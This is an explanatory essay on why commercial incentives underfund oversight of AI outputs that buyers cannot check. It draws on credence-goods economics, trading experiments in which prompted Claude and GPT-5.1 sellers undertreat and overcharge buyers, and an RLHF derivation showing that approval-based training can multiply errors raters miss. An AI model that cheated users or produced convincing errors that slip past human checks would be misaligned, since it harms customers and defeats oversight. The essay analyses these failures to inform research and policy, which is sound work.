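# Why markets fail to reward oversight of AI outputs that customers cannot check

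## The argument and the claims it depends on

A company that buys code from an AI system can run it. If the code crashes, the company knows within seconds, and it complains, asks again or takes its business elsewhere. Suppose the same company buys a report on which markets to enter over the next fifteen years. The report reads well and its figures are plausible, but its central assumption is wrong, and neither the company's strategists nor anyone they consult can find the error. The company pays, and orders another report the next year. If the strategy fails a decade later, the company could blame a recession, a competitor or bad execution.

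According to one economic argument about AI safety, an AI company loses no sales over errors its customers cannot find, so it has too little reason to pay for methods of finding them, and the money for such methods has to come from somewhere other than sales. The core of this argument appeared in March 2023 in an online exchange about whether commercial pressure alone would make AI safe. The answer matters to funders because a government or charity achieves little by funding research that companies would have done anyway.

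### What is for sale and who judges it

A laboratory, here a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, sells access to those models. Some customers pay a monthly subscription for a chatbot. Others, mostly firms, send requests from their own software and pay by use. Both have to decide whether the outputs they receive (text, code, analysis, actions on a computer) were worth the price.

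Raters judge a model's outputs before customers do. During training, the laboratory pays them to mark which of two answers is better, or to write good answers for the model to copy. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *GPT-4 AI Unleashed*, a 2023 interview, understood that this work had already moved from crowd workers on sites such as Mechanical Turk to people with doctorates.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the raters' judgments to train the main model. A second model learns from their comparisons to predict which output a rater would prefer. The laboratory then has the main model produce many outputs, scores them with this second model, and adjusts the main model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This process raises predicted approval, and it also raises quality where raters can tell good work from bad.

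Customers cannot check an AI's output on a superhuman task, which is one where the people supervising the AI cannot evaluate its output unaided. Whether a task is superhuman therefore depends on who the supervisors are and how long they have. For example, ten engineers with a year might be able to evaluate a very large program that one rater could not evaluate in an afternoon. The LessWrong post *Scalable Oversight as a Quantitative Rather than Qualitative Problem* treats as central the case where people could eventually judge any single piece of the work, but the time required is prohibitive. A strategy report may be even harder to evaluate, because more hours of reading do not obviously help. It resembles what *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, one with no clear criteria for a good answer and on which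 human judgment is systematically flawed.

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI on tasks like these, usually with help from other AI systems. One model might criticise another's answer or break it into parts small enough for a person to judge. These methods aim to help the human supervisor make better judgments in the same amount of time.

### The premises, and what would refute them

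The steps of the argument are numbered below. The last step is a conclusion, but it has its own number because it can fail separately from the others.

1. Buyers pay for apparent quality, which is how good an output looks to them when they decide what to buy next.
2. On superhuman tasks, apparent quality and real quality come apart.
3. Errors that buyers do not detect therefore cost a laboratory no revenue.
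4. Oversight that finds those errors benefits everyone, but no single laboratory earns enough from it to cover the cost.
5. So laboratories provide too little of it.

Economists use the term "credence goods" for products whose quality buyers cannot judge even after using them, such as car repairs and medical treatment. In some of these markets, people do pay for more than appearances. The first premise would be false as stated if AI customers regularly paid extra for a system because an auditor they trust had vouched for it, even though its answers looked no better than a rival's. Contracts that tie the price to results years later would also count against it.

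Testing whether appearance and quality diverge requires an experimenter who knows the right answers to train a model on the approval of raters who don't, then check whether the model's accuracy keeps pace with that approval. If it does, on hard tasks and with strong models, the second premise is doubtful. The premise would also be doubtful if nearly everything customers want from advanced AI turned out to be hard to produce and easy to check. Nobody disputes that some gap exists. In 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* listed "producing convincing text that is subtly false" among the model's limitations. But a system card for one early model cannot establish how large the gap gets on superhuman tasks.

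The claim about revenue is stronger than it needs to be. Let $p$ be the detection probability, the chance that a buyer discovers an error in time to change what he buys or pays. Let $L$ be the revenue the laboratory loses if that happens, and $c$ what it would cost to prevent the error. A laboratory that looks only at revenue prevents the error when

$$pL > c.$$

Suppose an error would cost a company $10 million in lost contracts if customers discovered it, and $1 million to prevent. If the chance of discovery is 90 percent, the expected loss is $9 million, so prevention is worth the money. If the chance is 1 percent, the expected loss is $100,000, which is less than the cost of prevention. The break-even point is 10 percent. The argument therefore holds even if buyers catch a few errors, as long as the expected loss stays below the cost of prevention. It fails if discovery is rare but the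 resulting loss is large enough to justify prevention.

Scale could also defeat it, because a laboratory sells the same model to many customers and a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If 10,000 customers each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of noticing a certain kind of error, the chance that at least one notices is above 99.99 percent. This calculation depends on the chances being independent. Customers who all lack the knowledge needed to spot an error will all miss it, however many there are. Evidence against the third premise would be a record of customers leaving, or demanding discounts, over errors that were hard to find but came to light anyway.

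The fourth premise makes two independent claims: that buyers won't pay for oversight whose results they cannot see, and that rivals can copy a published method for free, which makes knowledge a public good. A laboratory that kept its oversight methods secret and won customers because of them would refute both claims. So would one that found the methods saved the company more than they cost, say by catching mistakes in its own research. But even a laboratory with good private reasons to invest in oversight might stop too early. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a "dangerous valley" in which a system is safe enough that its developer gains by releasing it but still too unsafe for the release to benefit society. The developer bears only part of the harm. The rest is an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction and is not reflected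 in the price.

The last of the five, "too little", is the hardest to test because it compares what laboratories spend with what they ought to spend. Guest and colleagues observe that alignment work (work on making AI systems act as their developers intend) also makes products more useful, and that public money for the useful part might just replace work companies would have done themselves. This suggests looking at how laboratories respond when outsiders pay for oversight research. If they cut their own spending by about the same amount, the market would have supplied the research anyway, but if total spending rises and the additional research finds errors that matter, the market would not have supplied it.

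### The exchange of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Soon afterwards, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk cited it in *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe* (2023) as proof that safety helps AI models sell. He noted that OpenAI had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and iteration before release. In the company's internal tests, GPT-4 was 82 percent less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40 percent more likely to give factual answers. Competitors had done worse, releasing models they had to withdraw and could no longer earn money from. Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, once people had shown that it invented academic papers, and Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after 16 hours of racist and inflammatory remarks.

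Tay and Galactica are good examples of the market punishing failures that are easy to detect. Anyone could see that Tay was racist, and a literature search was enough to expose Galactica's invented papers. The detection probability was close to one in both cases, and nobody in the dispute thinks the market ignores such errors. Belfield gives no case of a company that lost business over text that was convincing and subtly false. The 40 percent figure doesn't help much either, because a test can only mark as wrong what its builders know to be wrong.

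Leopold Aschenbrenner's post of 29 March, *Want to win the AGI race?*, accepted that people will be unable to check the outputs but drew the opposite conclusion. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) Current alignment techniques rely on human supervision, he argued, and people cannot reliably supervise a model that proposes, say, 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to understand. He thought nobody would let a company deploy a system that many experts believed had a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity. He expected society to respond late and clumsily but forcefully, as the United States did when it went from ignoring covid in February 2020 to locking down a few weeks later. A laboratory that could not show its model was safe would then be unable to deploy it, however capable the model was. Even if this happened in only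 half of possible futures, he reckoned, a solution would be enormously valuable commercially.

In the LessWrong discussion of *Want to win the AGI race?*, a user called Akash answered him and extended the criticism to Belfield's article. Akash agreed that safety matters to a laboratory's business and expected commercial incentives to prevent embarrassments like the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that February. But Akash objected that these incentives push companies to make a system that *appears* to do what users want, and do not particularly reward making one that actually does so and continues to as it becomes more powerful. Akash added that the research with the clearest commercial payoff is the least likely to lack funding, so people who care about safety should spend their effort on other work.

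The reply contains the first two premises and something close to the conclusion. It does not mention lost revenue or public goods, and the neglected work it lists includes only "the most ambitious types" of scalable oversight. It is therefore compatible with laboratories paying for a fair amount of ordinary scalable oversight. Readers have to supply the middle steps of the full economic argument, which are the most open to doubt.

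Another commenter defended Aschenbrenner, arguing that his case didn't rest on customers alone. In this reading, governments, the press, campaigners and perhaps industry standards would together make it nearly impossible to release a very powerful misaligned model, and they would use tests that are harder to fool than an ordinary user's impressions. A user called deep, commenting on another copy of the post, argued that the more safety concerns restrict what a laboratory can deploy, the more safety work becomes a complement to capabilities work, because the company needs both before it can sell.

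This is a serious objection to the premises as they stand, because it changes what triggers the penalty. Customers punish errors that are discovered, but a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which is Aschenbrenner's own comparison, withholds approval until the applicant provides evidence of safety. A laboratory that cannot check its model would then lose the whole market even if nobody had ever found an error in it, so the penalty would no longer depend on the probability of detection.

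Regulation doesn't entirely remove the difficulty of checking, though. Someone at the agency has to judge the evidence, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment can be compelling and badly wrong. The pressure Aschenbrenner describes also centers on catastrophes. His examples are a newly designed bioweapon, AI copying itself across the internet, and hackers inside the big banks. A mistaken assumption in a strategy report won't lead to a Senate hearing. Methods that laboratories develop to satisfy a regulator might also work on strategy reports, but that would be a lucky by-product.

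Another commenter in the LessWrong thread, who roughly agreed with Akash, put the chance that obvious, egregious failures would force laboratories to solve scalable oversight at about 25 percent, because basic techniques get better at preventing whatever people can measure well. The commenter gave about a 50 percent chance that alignment would become the binding constraint on deployment, and went no higher because research that makes viruses more dangerous continued even after covid had drawn attention to its risks. Both numbers are one person's guesses, but they show that much of the disagreement is about politics. Aschenbrenner also allowed that society's response might be "totally ineffectual".

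### Two claims the argument can do without

The argument's premises concern what revenue rewards, so they can hold even if laboratories care about safety. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* is a laboratory's own published research on the problem, and Aschenbrenner believed that the laboratories' chief executives had privately worried about AI risk for years. A laboratory whose staff are worried will pay for oversight out of conviction, and the amount will depend on how strong that conviction is and how closely its rivals are following. A large oversight budget therefore counts against the conclusion that laboratories do too little, but it does not show that customers are paying for oversight.

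The AI systems also do not have to deceive anyone on purpose. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, use "scheming" for an AI that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, and their whole paper is about what can go wrong without it. If the human judgments used in training are systematically flawed, the model learns the flaws, and its remaining errors will tend to be ones that human reviewers also miss. Human experts can also share a mistake without anyone deceiving them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium through which light supposedly travelled, and gave it up only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. The company with the fifteen-year strategy has to decide about next year's report long before any such correction arrives, and a guarantee that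 the AI had no hidden objective would not help it find the mistake.

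## How sellers behave when buyers cannot judge quality

Economists classify products by when the buyer learns how good they are. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, such as clothes, which buyers can judge by inspecting them before they pay, from experience goods, such as wine, which they can judge only by using them. In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, such as car repairs, which buyers cannot fully judge even after using them. A car's owner can tell that it runs again, but not whether it needed a new gearbox.

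AI outputs fall into all three classes. A company can look at a logo before using it, and can find out whether code crashes by running it. The fifteen-year strategy report is a credence good. The class also depends on the buyer, since a tax lawyer can judge AI tax advice that a shopkeeper has to take on trust. Medicine offers some evidence that sellers respond to this difference. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may simply dislike surgery, but the figure is also consistent with surgeons recommending fewer needless operations to patients who can judge the advice.

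According to Dulleck and colleagues, economists use "credence good" in two senses. In the first, the buyer doesn't know what he needs but notices how he fares afterwards. A patient cannot tell whether he needs an operation, but he knows whether he is still in pain. In the second, the buyer knows what he wants but cannot tell whether he got it, as with organic food or tuna caught without harming dolphins. The strategy report is closer to the second kind, because the company wants a report with sound assumptions and cannot tell from the following year's events whether it got one. In most of the experiments below, the buyer is like the patient and learns after each purchase whether the seller solved his problem, but buyers of work on superhuman tasks will often know less than that.

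### Overpaying and underpaying

George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market describes what happens when buyers know that some of the goods on sale are bad but not which ones. A bad car is a "lemon" in American slang, and economists call this the lemons model. Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, wrote it out for AI systems. Let $\lambda$ be the share of lemons on the market, $u_H$ what a good system is worth to the buyer and $u_L$ what a lemon is worth. A buyer who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average:

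$$(1-\lambda)\,u_H + \lambda\,u_L.$$

In the experiment, a good system earned its user 27 coins per decision on average, and a low-quality system, or "lemon", earned 4.5. If three systems in ten are lemons, the average is 20.25 coins. If nine in ten are, it is 6.75. A company that needs 15 coins to cover the cost of a good system can do business in the first market but has to leave the second. Its departure raises the share of lemons, which lowers the average value and therefore the price, and drives out the next-best seller. This process is commonly called a "death spiral".

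Akerlof's "The Market for Lemons" describes sceptical buyers, who know roughly how bad the average product is and won't pay more than an average product is worth. A trusting buyer assumes the work is good and pays full price for it. In both cases the price is the same whether the seller was careful or careless, so a seller who improves his work earns no more than before.

The argument's third premise, that undetected errors cost a laboratory no revenue, holds when buyers are trusting. But sceptical buyers assume that the errors are there and pay less, so even errors that nobody ever finds reduce the industry's revenue. A single laboratory cannot win that money back by improving, because buyers apply the discount to every laboratory. If it halves its error rate, the market average improves a little and its rivals share the benefit. The premise is therefore safer as a claim about what one laboratory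 earns by improving than as a claim about what errors cost all laboratories together. Unlike laboratories with trusting buyers, those with sceptical buyers also have a reason to want some way of proving their quality.

Buyers of AI seem to misjudge when to trust it. Erlei and colleagues asked 330 people to make 30 decisions each about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, or whether a hotel review was fake. For every decision, participants could use their own judgment or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 percent of the time, and bad ones, called lemons, 15 percent. One group of 150 participants saw only the systems' names, while another 150 saw accuracy labels that exposed two lemons in three. People used the systems too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common. Their estimates of how many lemons there were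 hardly improved, although they learned after each decision whether it had been correct.

Hidden quality doesn't account for all of the distrust. The remaining 30 participants saw labels that identified the good systems with certainty. They still handed over only 57.7 percent of their decisions, even though earlier studies suggested that people working alone got these tasks right only 50 to 60 percent of the time. The experiment cannot show a death spiral, because the cost of using a system was fixed and no sellers could leave.

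### What a seller earns by preventing errors

An invented example shows how the seller's interest can differ from the buyer's. An AI company sells strategy reports on annual contracts, and one contract in ten includes a report with a serious error. Better oversight would cut the rate to one in fifty but would cost $40,000 per contract. A buyer who discovers an error does not renew, which costs the seller $1,000,000. Any error, discovered or not, costs the buyer $1,500,000 in bad decisions.

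Oversight lowers the error rate by 8 percentage points, so it saves the buyer 0.08 × $1,500,000, or $120,000 per contract, which is three times its $40,000 cost. The seller gains $p$ × 0.08 × $1,000,000, where $p$ is the probability that the buyer detects an error. If buyers discover 90 percent of errors, the seller gains $72,000, or $32,000 after paying for the oversight. If they discover 5 percent, the seller gains $4,000 and would lose $36,000 by paying for it. The seller breaks even at a detection probability of 0.5. The buyer gains $120,000 at any detection probability, because a wrong assumption does the same damage whether or not the buyer traces it to the report.

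The general case builds on the earlier condition for preventing a single error, $pL > c$. Let $e_0$ be the error rate without the extra oversight, $e_1$ the rate with it and $H$ the harm that an error does to the buyer, and let $c$ now be the cost of the oversight per contract. The seller pays for oversight when

$$p\,(e_0-e_1)\,L > c,$$

which puts the break-even point at $p^* = c/[(e_0-e_1)L]$. Oversight is worth its cost to the buyer when $(e_0-e_1)H > c$. Sellers therefore fail to supply oversight that buyers would benefit from whenever

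$$p\,(e_0-e_1)\,L \;<\; c \;<\; (e_0-e_1)\,H.$$

In the example, with detection at 5 percent, this covers oversight that costs between $4,000 and $120,000 per contract. If every error were detected, the lower limit would rise to $80,000, still below $120,000, because a lost renewal costs the seller less than an error costs the buyer.

Charging extra for oversight does not work if the buyer cannot tell whether the seller did it. Suppose the oversight costs the seller $40,000 and saves the buyer $120,000. At an extra charge of $60,000, both would gain, and the seller would clear $20,000. But once the seller has the money, he can save $40,000 by skipping the work, and at a detection probability of 5 percent he would lose only $4,000 in expected renewals. A buyer who understands this won't pay the extra. He would need to see that the seller had done the oversight, though he would not need to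 be able to judge the report itself.

The same figures also show the sceptic's mistake. A buyer who expects 10 percent of reports to contain an error offers $150,000 less than he would for a perfect one. A seller who has cut his error rate to 2 percent should lose only $30,000, but he loses the same $150,000 as every other seller.

Some of the assumptions here may make the market look worse than it is. The example treats $L$ as one lost contract. If word of an error reached other customers and cost the seller $10 million, the break-even point would fall from 50 percent to 5 percent. The example also charges the full $40,000 to each contract, although much of the cost of an oversight method is research, which a laboratory pays for once. If the $40,000 covered ten contracts, the break-even point would again be 5 percent. A large laboratory with many customers could therefore find oversight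 worthwhile when a small one would not.

The example also makes the market look better than it is by giving every error the same chance of discovery. The $p$ in the formula should be the probability of detecting the errors that the *additional* oversight would remove. A company that already tests its products has probably dealt with the errors its customers would notice. Buyers might discover half of all errors but almost none of those that better oversight would prevent. The example leaves out any gains to the seller from oversight other than renewals, and it assumes that neither side would pay extra to avoid risk.

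### An experiment with 936 students

Dulleck and colleagues built a small market to test how people behave under these incentives. They divided 936 students into groups of four buyers and four sellers, who traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a buyer was equally likely to have a big problem or a small one and did not know which. Sellers first posted prices for two treatments. The cheap treatment cost the seller 2 points and fixed only small problems, while the expensive one cost 6 and fixed both. If a buyer traded with a seller, the seller learned which problem the buyer had and chose the treatment. A solved problem was worth 10 points to the buyer, and anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points.

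Sellers could cheat by giving the cheap treatment to a buyer with a big problem (undertreatment) or by charging for the expensive treatment after providing the cheap one (overcharging). They could also give the expensive treatment to a buyer who didn't need it (overtreatment), though in the basic market they did so at most 6 percent of the time. An AI company would undertreat if it delivered a difficult analysis without the checking it required, and overcharge if it billed for its largest model but ran a small one.

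The experiment varied four conditions, each either present or absent, which made 16 versions of the market:

- Under *liability*, sellers had to solve the buyer's problem.
- Under *verifiability*, sellers had to charge for the treatment they had actually provided.
- With *reputation*, buyers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before.
- With *competition*, buyers could choose among the four sellers instead of facing one at random.

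In a market with none of these, economic theory predicts no trade. A seller who cares only about money always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. The buyer then has an even chance of getting 10 points, which is worth 5 on average. Buyer and seller each get 1.6 points for staying out, and prices were whole numbers, so the buyer gains from trading only if the price is 3 or less. At a price of 3 the seller earns only 1 point, so he stays out. The theory also predicts that liability or verifiability alone should fix the market completely. Under verifiability a seller can charge 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one, which earns him 4 points either way. He then gains nothing by choosing the wrong treatment, and the buyer can see that from the prices.

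The table gives results for seven of the versions. Efficiency is the total gain that buyers and sellers made from trade, over what they would have received for staying out, as a share of the possible gain.

| Conditions present | Buyers who traded | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Liability | 82% | impossible | 75% | 84% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | impossible | 16% |
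| Liability and verifiability | 82% | impossible | impossible | 81% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Competition | 73% | 73% | 79% | 13% |
| Reputation and competition | 85% | 64% | 62% | 14% |

Liability had by far the largest effect. It didn't stop overcharging, but overcharging only moves money from buyer to seller, while undertreatment leaves the buyer's problem unsolved. Liability in this experiment was much stronger than any legal rule, however, because the software prevented sellers from undertreating, and no buyer had to prove anything to a court. The result therefore shows how well a market works when sellers cannot undertreat. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that real liability requires someone to establish the outcome, and ask how a patient could prove that he is in pain. Liability also raised the average price buyers paid, from 7.08 to 7.77 points.

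Letting buyers verify which treatment they had received made almost no difference, contrary to the theory. Sellers posted prices with equal profit on both treatments only about 4 percent of the time. They most often charged 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. These prices look fair because they would split the gains equally if the seller were honest, but they reward undertreatment, since the seller earns 4 points on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one. Knowing what the seller did was little use to buyers who didn't know what they needed. For the same reason, a customer could not tell whether an AI's answer was right from an itemised bill showing which model ran and for how long.

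Competition cut the average price from 7.08 to 5.35 points and brought in more buyers, but it did not make sellers more honest. This weakens the case for expecting rivalry between laboratories to improve quality that customers cannot see. Price competition can even make matters worse if good work costs the seller more than the going price, as it did here, where the expensive treatment cost 6 points.

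The results for reputation are the most relevant to the detection probability. When buyers could recognise sellers, they were more willing to trade and were overcharged less, but undertreatment stayed about the same. Earlier experiments by Steffen Huck, Gabriele Lünser and Jean-Robert Tyran had found large benefits from reputation in markets for experience goods. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that detection may explain the difference, because buyers in the earlier experiments always discovered cheating and buyers in theirs sometimes did not. For instance, a buyer with a small problem never learned that his seller would have undertreated a big one. This comparison between separate studies is suggestive at best. The 2011 buyers also knew only their own history with a seller, so public reviews might have worked better.

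The safeguards worked somewhat better together. With verifiability, reputation and competition all present, undertreatment fell to 36 percent and efficiency reached 46 percent. This was the best result without liability, but more than half of the possible gains were still unrealised.

The buyers' behaviour fits the distinction between trust and scepticism in two ways. In the markets without liability, reputation or competition, 57 percent of buyers traded again in the round after a seller had served them adequately, but only 32 percent did so after undertreatment. Because these buyers could not tell one seller from another, the lost business fell on whichever seller they met next, honest or not. Buyers were also too trusting overall. In the market with no safeguards, they earned an average of 1.00 point per round, when they could have earned 1.6 by not trading.

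The experimental market survived, contrary to the prediction, partly because many sellers behaved better than the theory assumes. About 27 percent of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds, while 13 of the 48 provided the cheap one every time. This honesty matters for the argument about AI because that argument concerns only what revenue rewards. Students playing for an average of 14 euros may give up less by being honest than a company with investors would. They may also cheat in different ways from professionals. Overtreatment was rare in the experiment, but the US Department of Transportation estimated from a survey that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

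### Markets with AI buyers and sellers

The economist Alexander Erlei has since run versions of this market with language models. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025), four sellers competed for four buyers in a single round, with nearly the same costs and payoffs as in 2011. The AI participants were copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024. Erlei tested markets with AI on both sides, people on both sides, and human buyers with AI sellers.

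When AI played both sides, every buyer traded under liability, but none traded in any market without it. In those markets, the sellers' prices were too high, and buyers were right to stay away if they expected sellers to cheat. That expectation was mostly correct. When told to maximise its own earnings, Claude almost always undertreated and overcharged, and it often cheated when given no goal. When told to care about fairness, or about the joint earnings of buyer and seller, it was mostly honest in the market with no safeguards. However, buyers could not see these instructions, so they avoided honest sellers too, which is an extreme form of the lemons problem.

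Human buyers were less suspicious than the AI buyers, but they trusted AI sellers less than human ones. Without safeguards, 66 percent approached a human seller, and between 44 and 50 percent approached an AI seller, depending on what data the AI had received. Under liability the difference disappeared, and 77 or 78 percent approached either kind.

The AI sellers also earned more than the human sellers while serving buyers worse. In the market without safeguards, each group of four human sellers earned 3.2 points and their buyers earned 7.4. Groups of AI sellers earned between 5.19 and 10.00 points, and their buyers between 3.58 and −0.79. Erlei concludes that sellers may have an incentive to deploy AI in ways that harm their customers. Part of this gap comes from the instructions, because he told the AI sellers to care only about the seller's earnings, while the human sellers could follow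 their consciences. Only 15 to 20 percent of the human sellers overcharged. But a company also chooses its AI's instructions, and in this market selfish instructions earned sellers more.

In a further experiment, human sellers could delegate their decisions to an AI and choose its goal. Most delegated, and many told the AI to maximise joint earnings. When buyers could see the goal, sellers who had chosen joint earnings drew customers away from selfish sellers, and the market did better than the one without AI. The improvement disappeared if the goal was hidden. This is evidence against the most pessimistic version of the argument, because buyers rewarded good conduct even though they couldn't judge the treatment. They could do this because the experimenter guaranteed that the AI had received the goal they were shown. A laboratory would have to convince customers itself that its model had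 been given the stated goal and reliably pursued it.

Buyers in a single-round market cannot learn from bad experiences, so Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, also simulated 16-round markets with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as both buyers and sellers. They ran 600 single-round markets, and 15 longer ones for each combination of conditions. In the single-round markets without safeguards, buyers traded only with sellers instructed to maximise joint earnings. In the longer markets, sellers soon cut their prices and most buyers entered, but sellers kept cheating. Where sellers competed and there was no other safeguard, GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal undertreated 99.8 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for the students in 2011. Sellers instructed to be fair undertreated 1.7 percent of the time.

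The AI buyers did little to discourage this. They looked at how low the prices were and ignored what the gap between the two prices implied about the seller's incentives. They also used reputation erratically. When sellers had selfish instructions, buyers who could recognise individual sellers earned $55 per market over the 16 rounds, against $160 for buyers who could not. Buyers would have earned $102 by never trading. When sellers had no stated goal, recognising them raised buyers' earnings from $103 to $184. The results for GPT-5.1 do not support the hope that companies will soon have AI purchasing agents that are harder to fool than human managers, at least without special training or instructions for the job.

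Erlei and Meub also report that many AI markets were more efficient than the human ones, but the efficiency figures are not on the same scale. In the competitive market without safeguards, for example, efficiency was 47 percent with AI sellers that had no stated goal and 13 percent with students. The students' figure deducts the 1.6 points that buyers and sellers could each have had for staying out. The AI figure deducts only the buyers' 1.6 points, because the AI sellers received nothing if they didn't trade. The undertreatment rates are a better basis for comparison.

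Both studies have a larger limitation as evidence about AI laboratories, because they test how a model behaves when prompted to play a participant in a trading game. A small change in its instructions can turn near-total cheating into near-total honesty. The company that sells access to the model is a different kind of seller, with lawyers, engineers and a brand. The findings about buyers apply more easily. People are warier of AI sellers when nothing protects buyers, and low prices can repeatedly draw AI buyers into bad deals.

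### When the seller does not know either

In the 2011 experiment and both of its AI successors, the seller's diagnosis is free and always correct. A seller who undertreats therefore knows it, just as a mechanic who leaves worn brake pads in place knows they are worn. An AI company that sells a strategy report usually doesn't know whether the report is wrong. Its staff never read it, and they might not find an error if they did. The company may know from tests that its model gets 10 percent of questions wrong when the answers are known, but it can't tell from this which reports are wrong, or how often the model errs on questions nobody can answer. The buyer's problem is then partly that the seller doesn't know either, and the seller may have no hidden information to disclose.

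Honesty helps less when sellers cannot judge quality either. Honest sellers kept the students' market going because they knew the right treatment and chose to provide it. An honest laboratory that cannot check a report will sell the same wrong one as a dishonest laboratory, unless its honesty leads it to spend money on finding the errors. Under liability rules, a mechanic can meet his obligations by doing the repair properly, but a laboratory facing claims for errors it cannot find has to develop better oversight, turn the work down, or raise its prices to cover the payouts.

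Oversight gives the seller new information, which it may not want. Suppose the company in the worked example has never measured its error rate. If it learns that one report in ten is wrong, it has to pay for a remedy, warn its customers or keep quiet. If it keeps quiet, it will know something its customers don't, as in the standard theory of hidden information, and it will take on the legal risk that comes with that. A company whose customers will almost never discover the errors may prefer not to measure them.

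Research on experts who can be wrong suggests that sellers may also pass up accuracy to protect their reputations. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) studies a market where experts differ in ability, sometimes misjudge the customer's problem, and can pay for an algorithmic aid to supplement their judgment. In theory, a skilled expert may refuse the aid to stand out, because customers cannot tell skilled experts from unskilled ones when both use it. In an online experiment, skilled experts were significantly less likely to buy the aid than unskilled ones. Experts in general bought it too seldom, and its availability did not change how honest they were. It is unclear how far this applies to AI laboratories, since customers may well take heavy spending on oversight as a good sign.

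Sellers and buyers have more reason to cooperate when neither knows where a product fails than when the seller is hiding it. A mechanic who cheats has a reason to keep his customers uninformed, because he loses money when they learn more about cars. A laboratory that does not know where its model goes wrong isn't profiting from a secret, and it could use the same information its customers need. The two might therefore agree to share the cost of oversight, provided that the customer could tell whether the laboratory had acted on the findings.

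## How training on approval produces errors that people miss

A laboratory has to train its model even when it doesn't know where the model goes wrong. When a computer can check the work, as with arithmetic or a program that comes with tests, the laboratory can reward correct answers directly. A strategy report has no answer key, so laboratories rely on the judgment of people who read it. RLHF trains the model on those judgments, which therefore affect the errors that remain in the finished model.

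### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The second model in RLHF, which learns to predict raters' choices between pairs of answers, is called the reward model. It reads a request and an answer and returns a number, the reward $r$. Laboratories commonly fit it with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking competitors from paired contests. The formula makes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

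$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, raters should choose each one half the time. If one answer's reward is higher by 1, raters should choose it about 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The formula has no term for truth, so a false answer that raters choose as often as a true one gets the same reward.

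When the laboratory trains the main model to earn high rewards, it usually subtracts a penalty if the model drifts far from where it started, because the reward model is unreliable on answers unlike any that raters have seen. If $\pi_0$ is the model before this training and $\pi$ the model after it, the laboratory looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\text{average reward} \;-\; \beta \times \text{distance of } \pi \text{ from } \pi_0,$$

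where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. With the usual measure of distance (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), this problem has an exact solution. The new probability of each answer $y$ is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward:

$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Real training only approximates this formula, but the formula shows the main effect. Training makes whatever raters like more frequent, and when $\beta$ is small, even a slight preference increases that frequency by a large factor.

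In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) separate three easily confused quantities: whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time calls it correct, and what the reward model predicts. Training raises the reward model's prediction, and the laboratory hopes that correctness will rise with it.

### What selection removes and what it leaves

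Suppose a model writes strategy reports. Before RLHF, 60 percent are sound, 25 percent contain an error that raters notice, and 15 percent contain an error that raters miss. Raters prefer a sound report to one with a visible error 90 percent of the time, but they prefer a report with a hidden error to a sound one 60 percent of the time, because a precise but invented forecast can read better than an honest statement that nobody knows what will happen.

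The Bradley–Terry formula turns these preferences into rewards. If a sound report has a reward of 0, a report with a hidden error gets 0.41 and one with a visible error gets −2.20. The table shows the exact solution at three strengths of training.

| Training | Sound | Visible error | Hidden error | Visible errors as a share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 62.5% |
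| Mild ($\beta=1$) | 70.4% | 3.3% | 26.4% | 11.0% |
| Stronger ($\beta=0.5$) | 63.8% | 0.3% | 35.9% | 0.9% |
| Strongest ($\beta=0.25$) | 44.1% | 0.0% | 55.9% | under 0.1% |

Mild training raises the share of sound reports from 60 to 70 percent. The strongest training lowers it to 44 percent, even though almost every report would look fine to raters. A laboratory that measured only approval would see steady progress.

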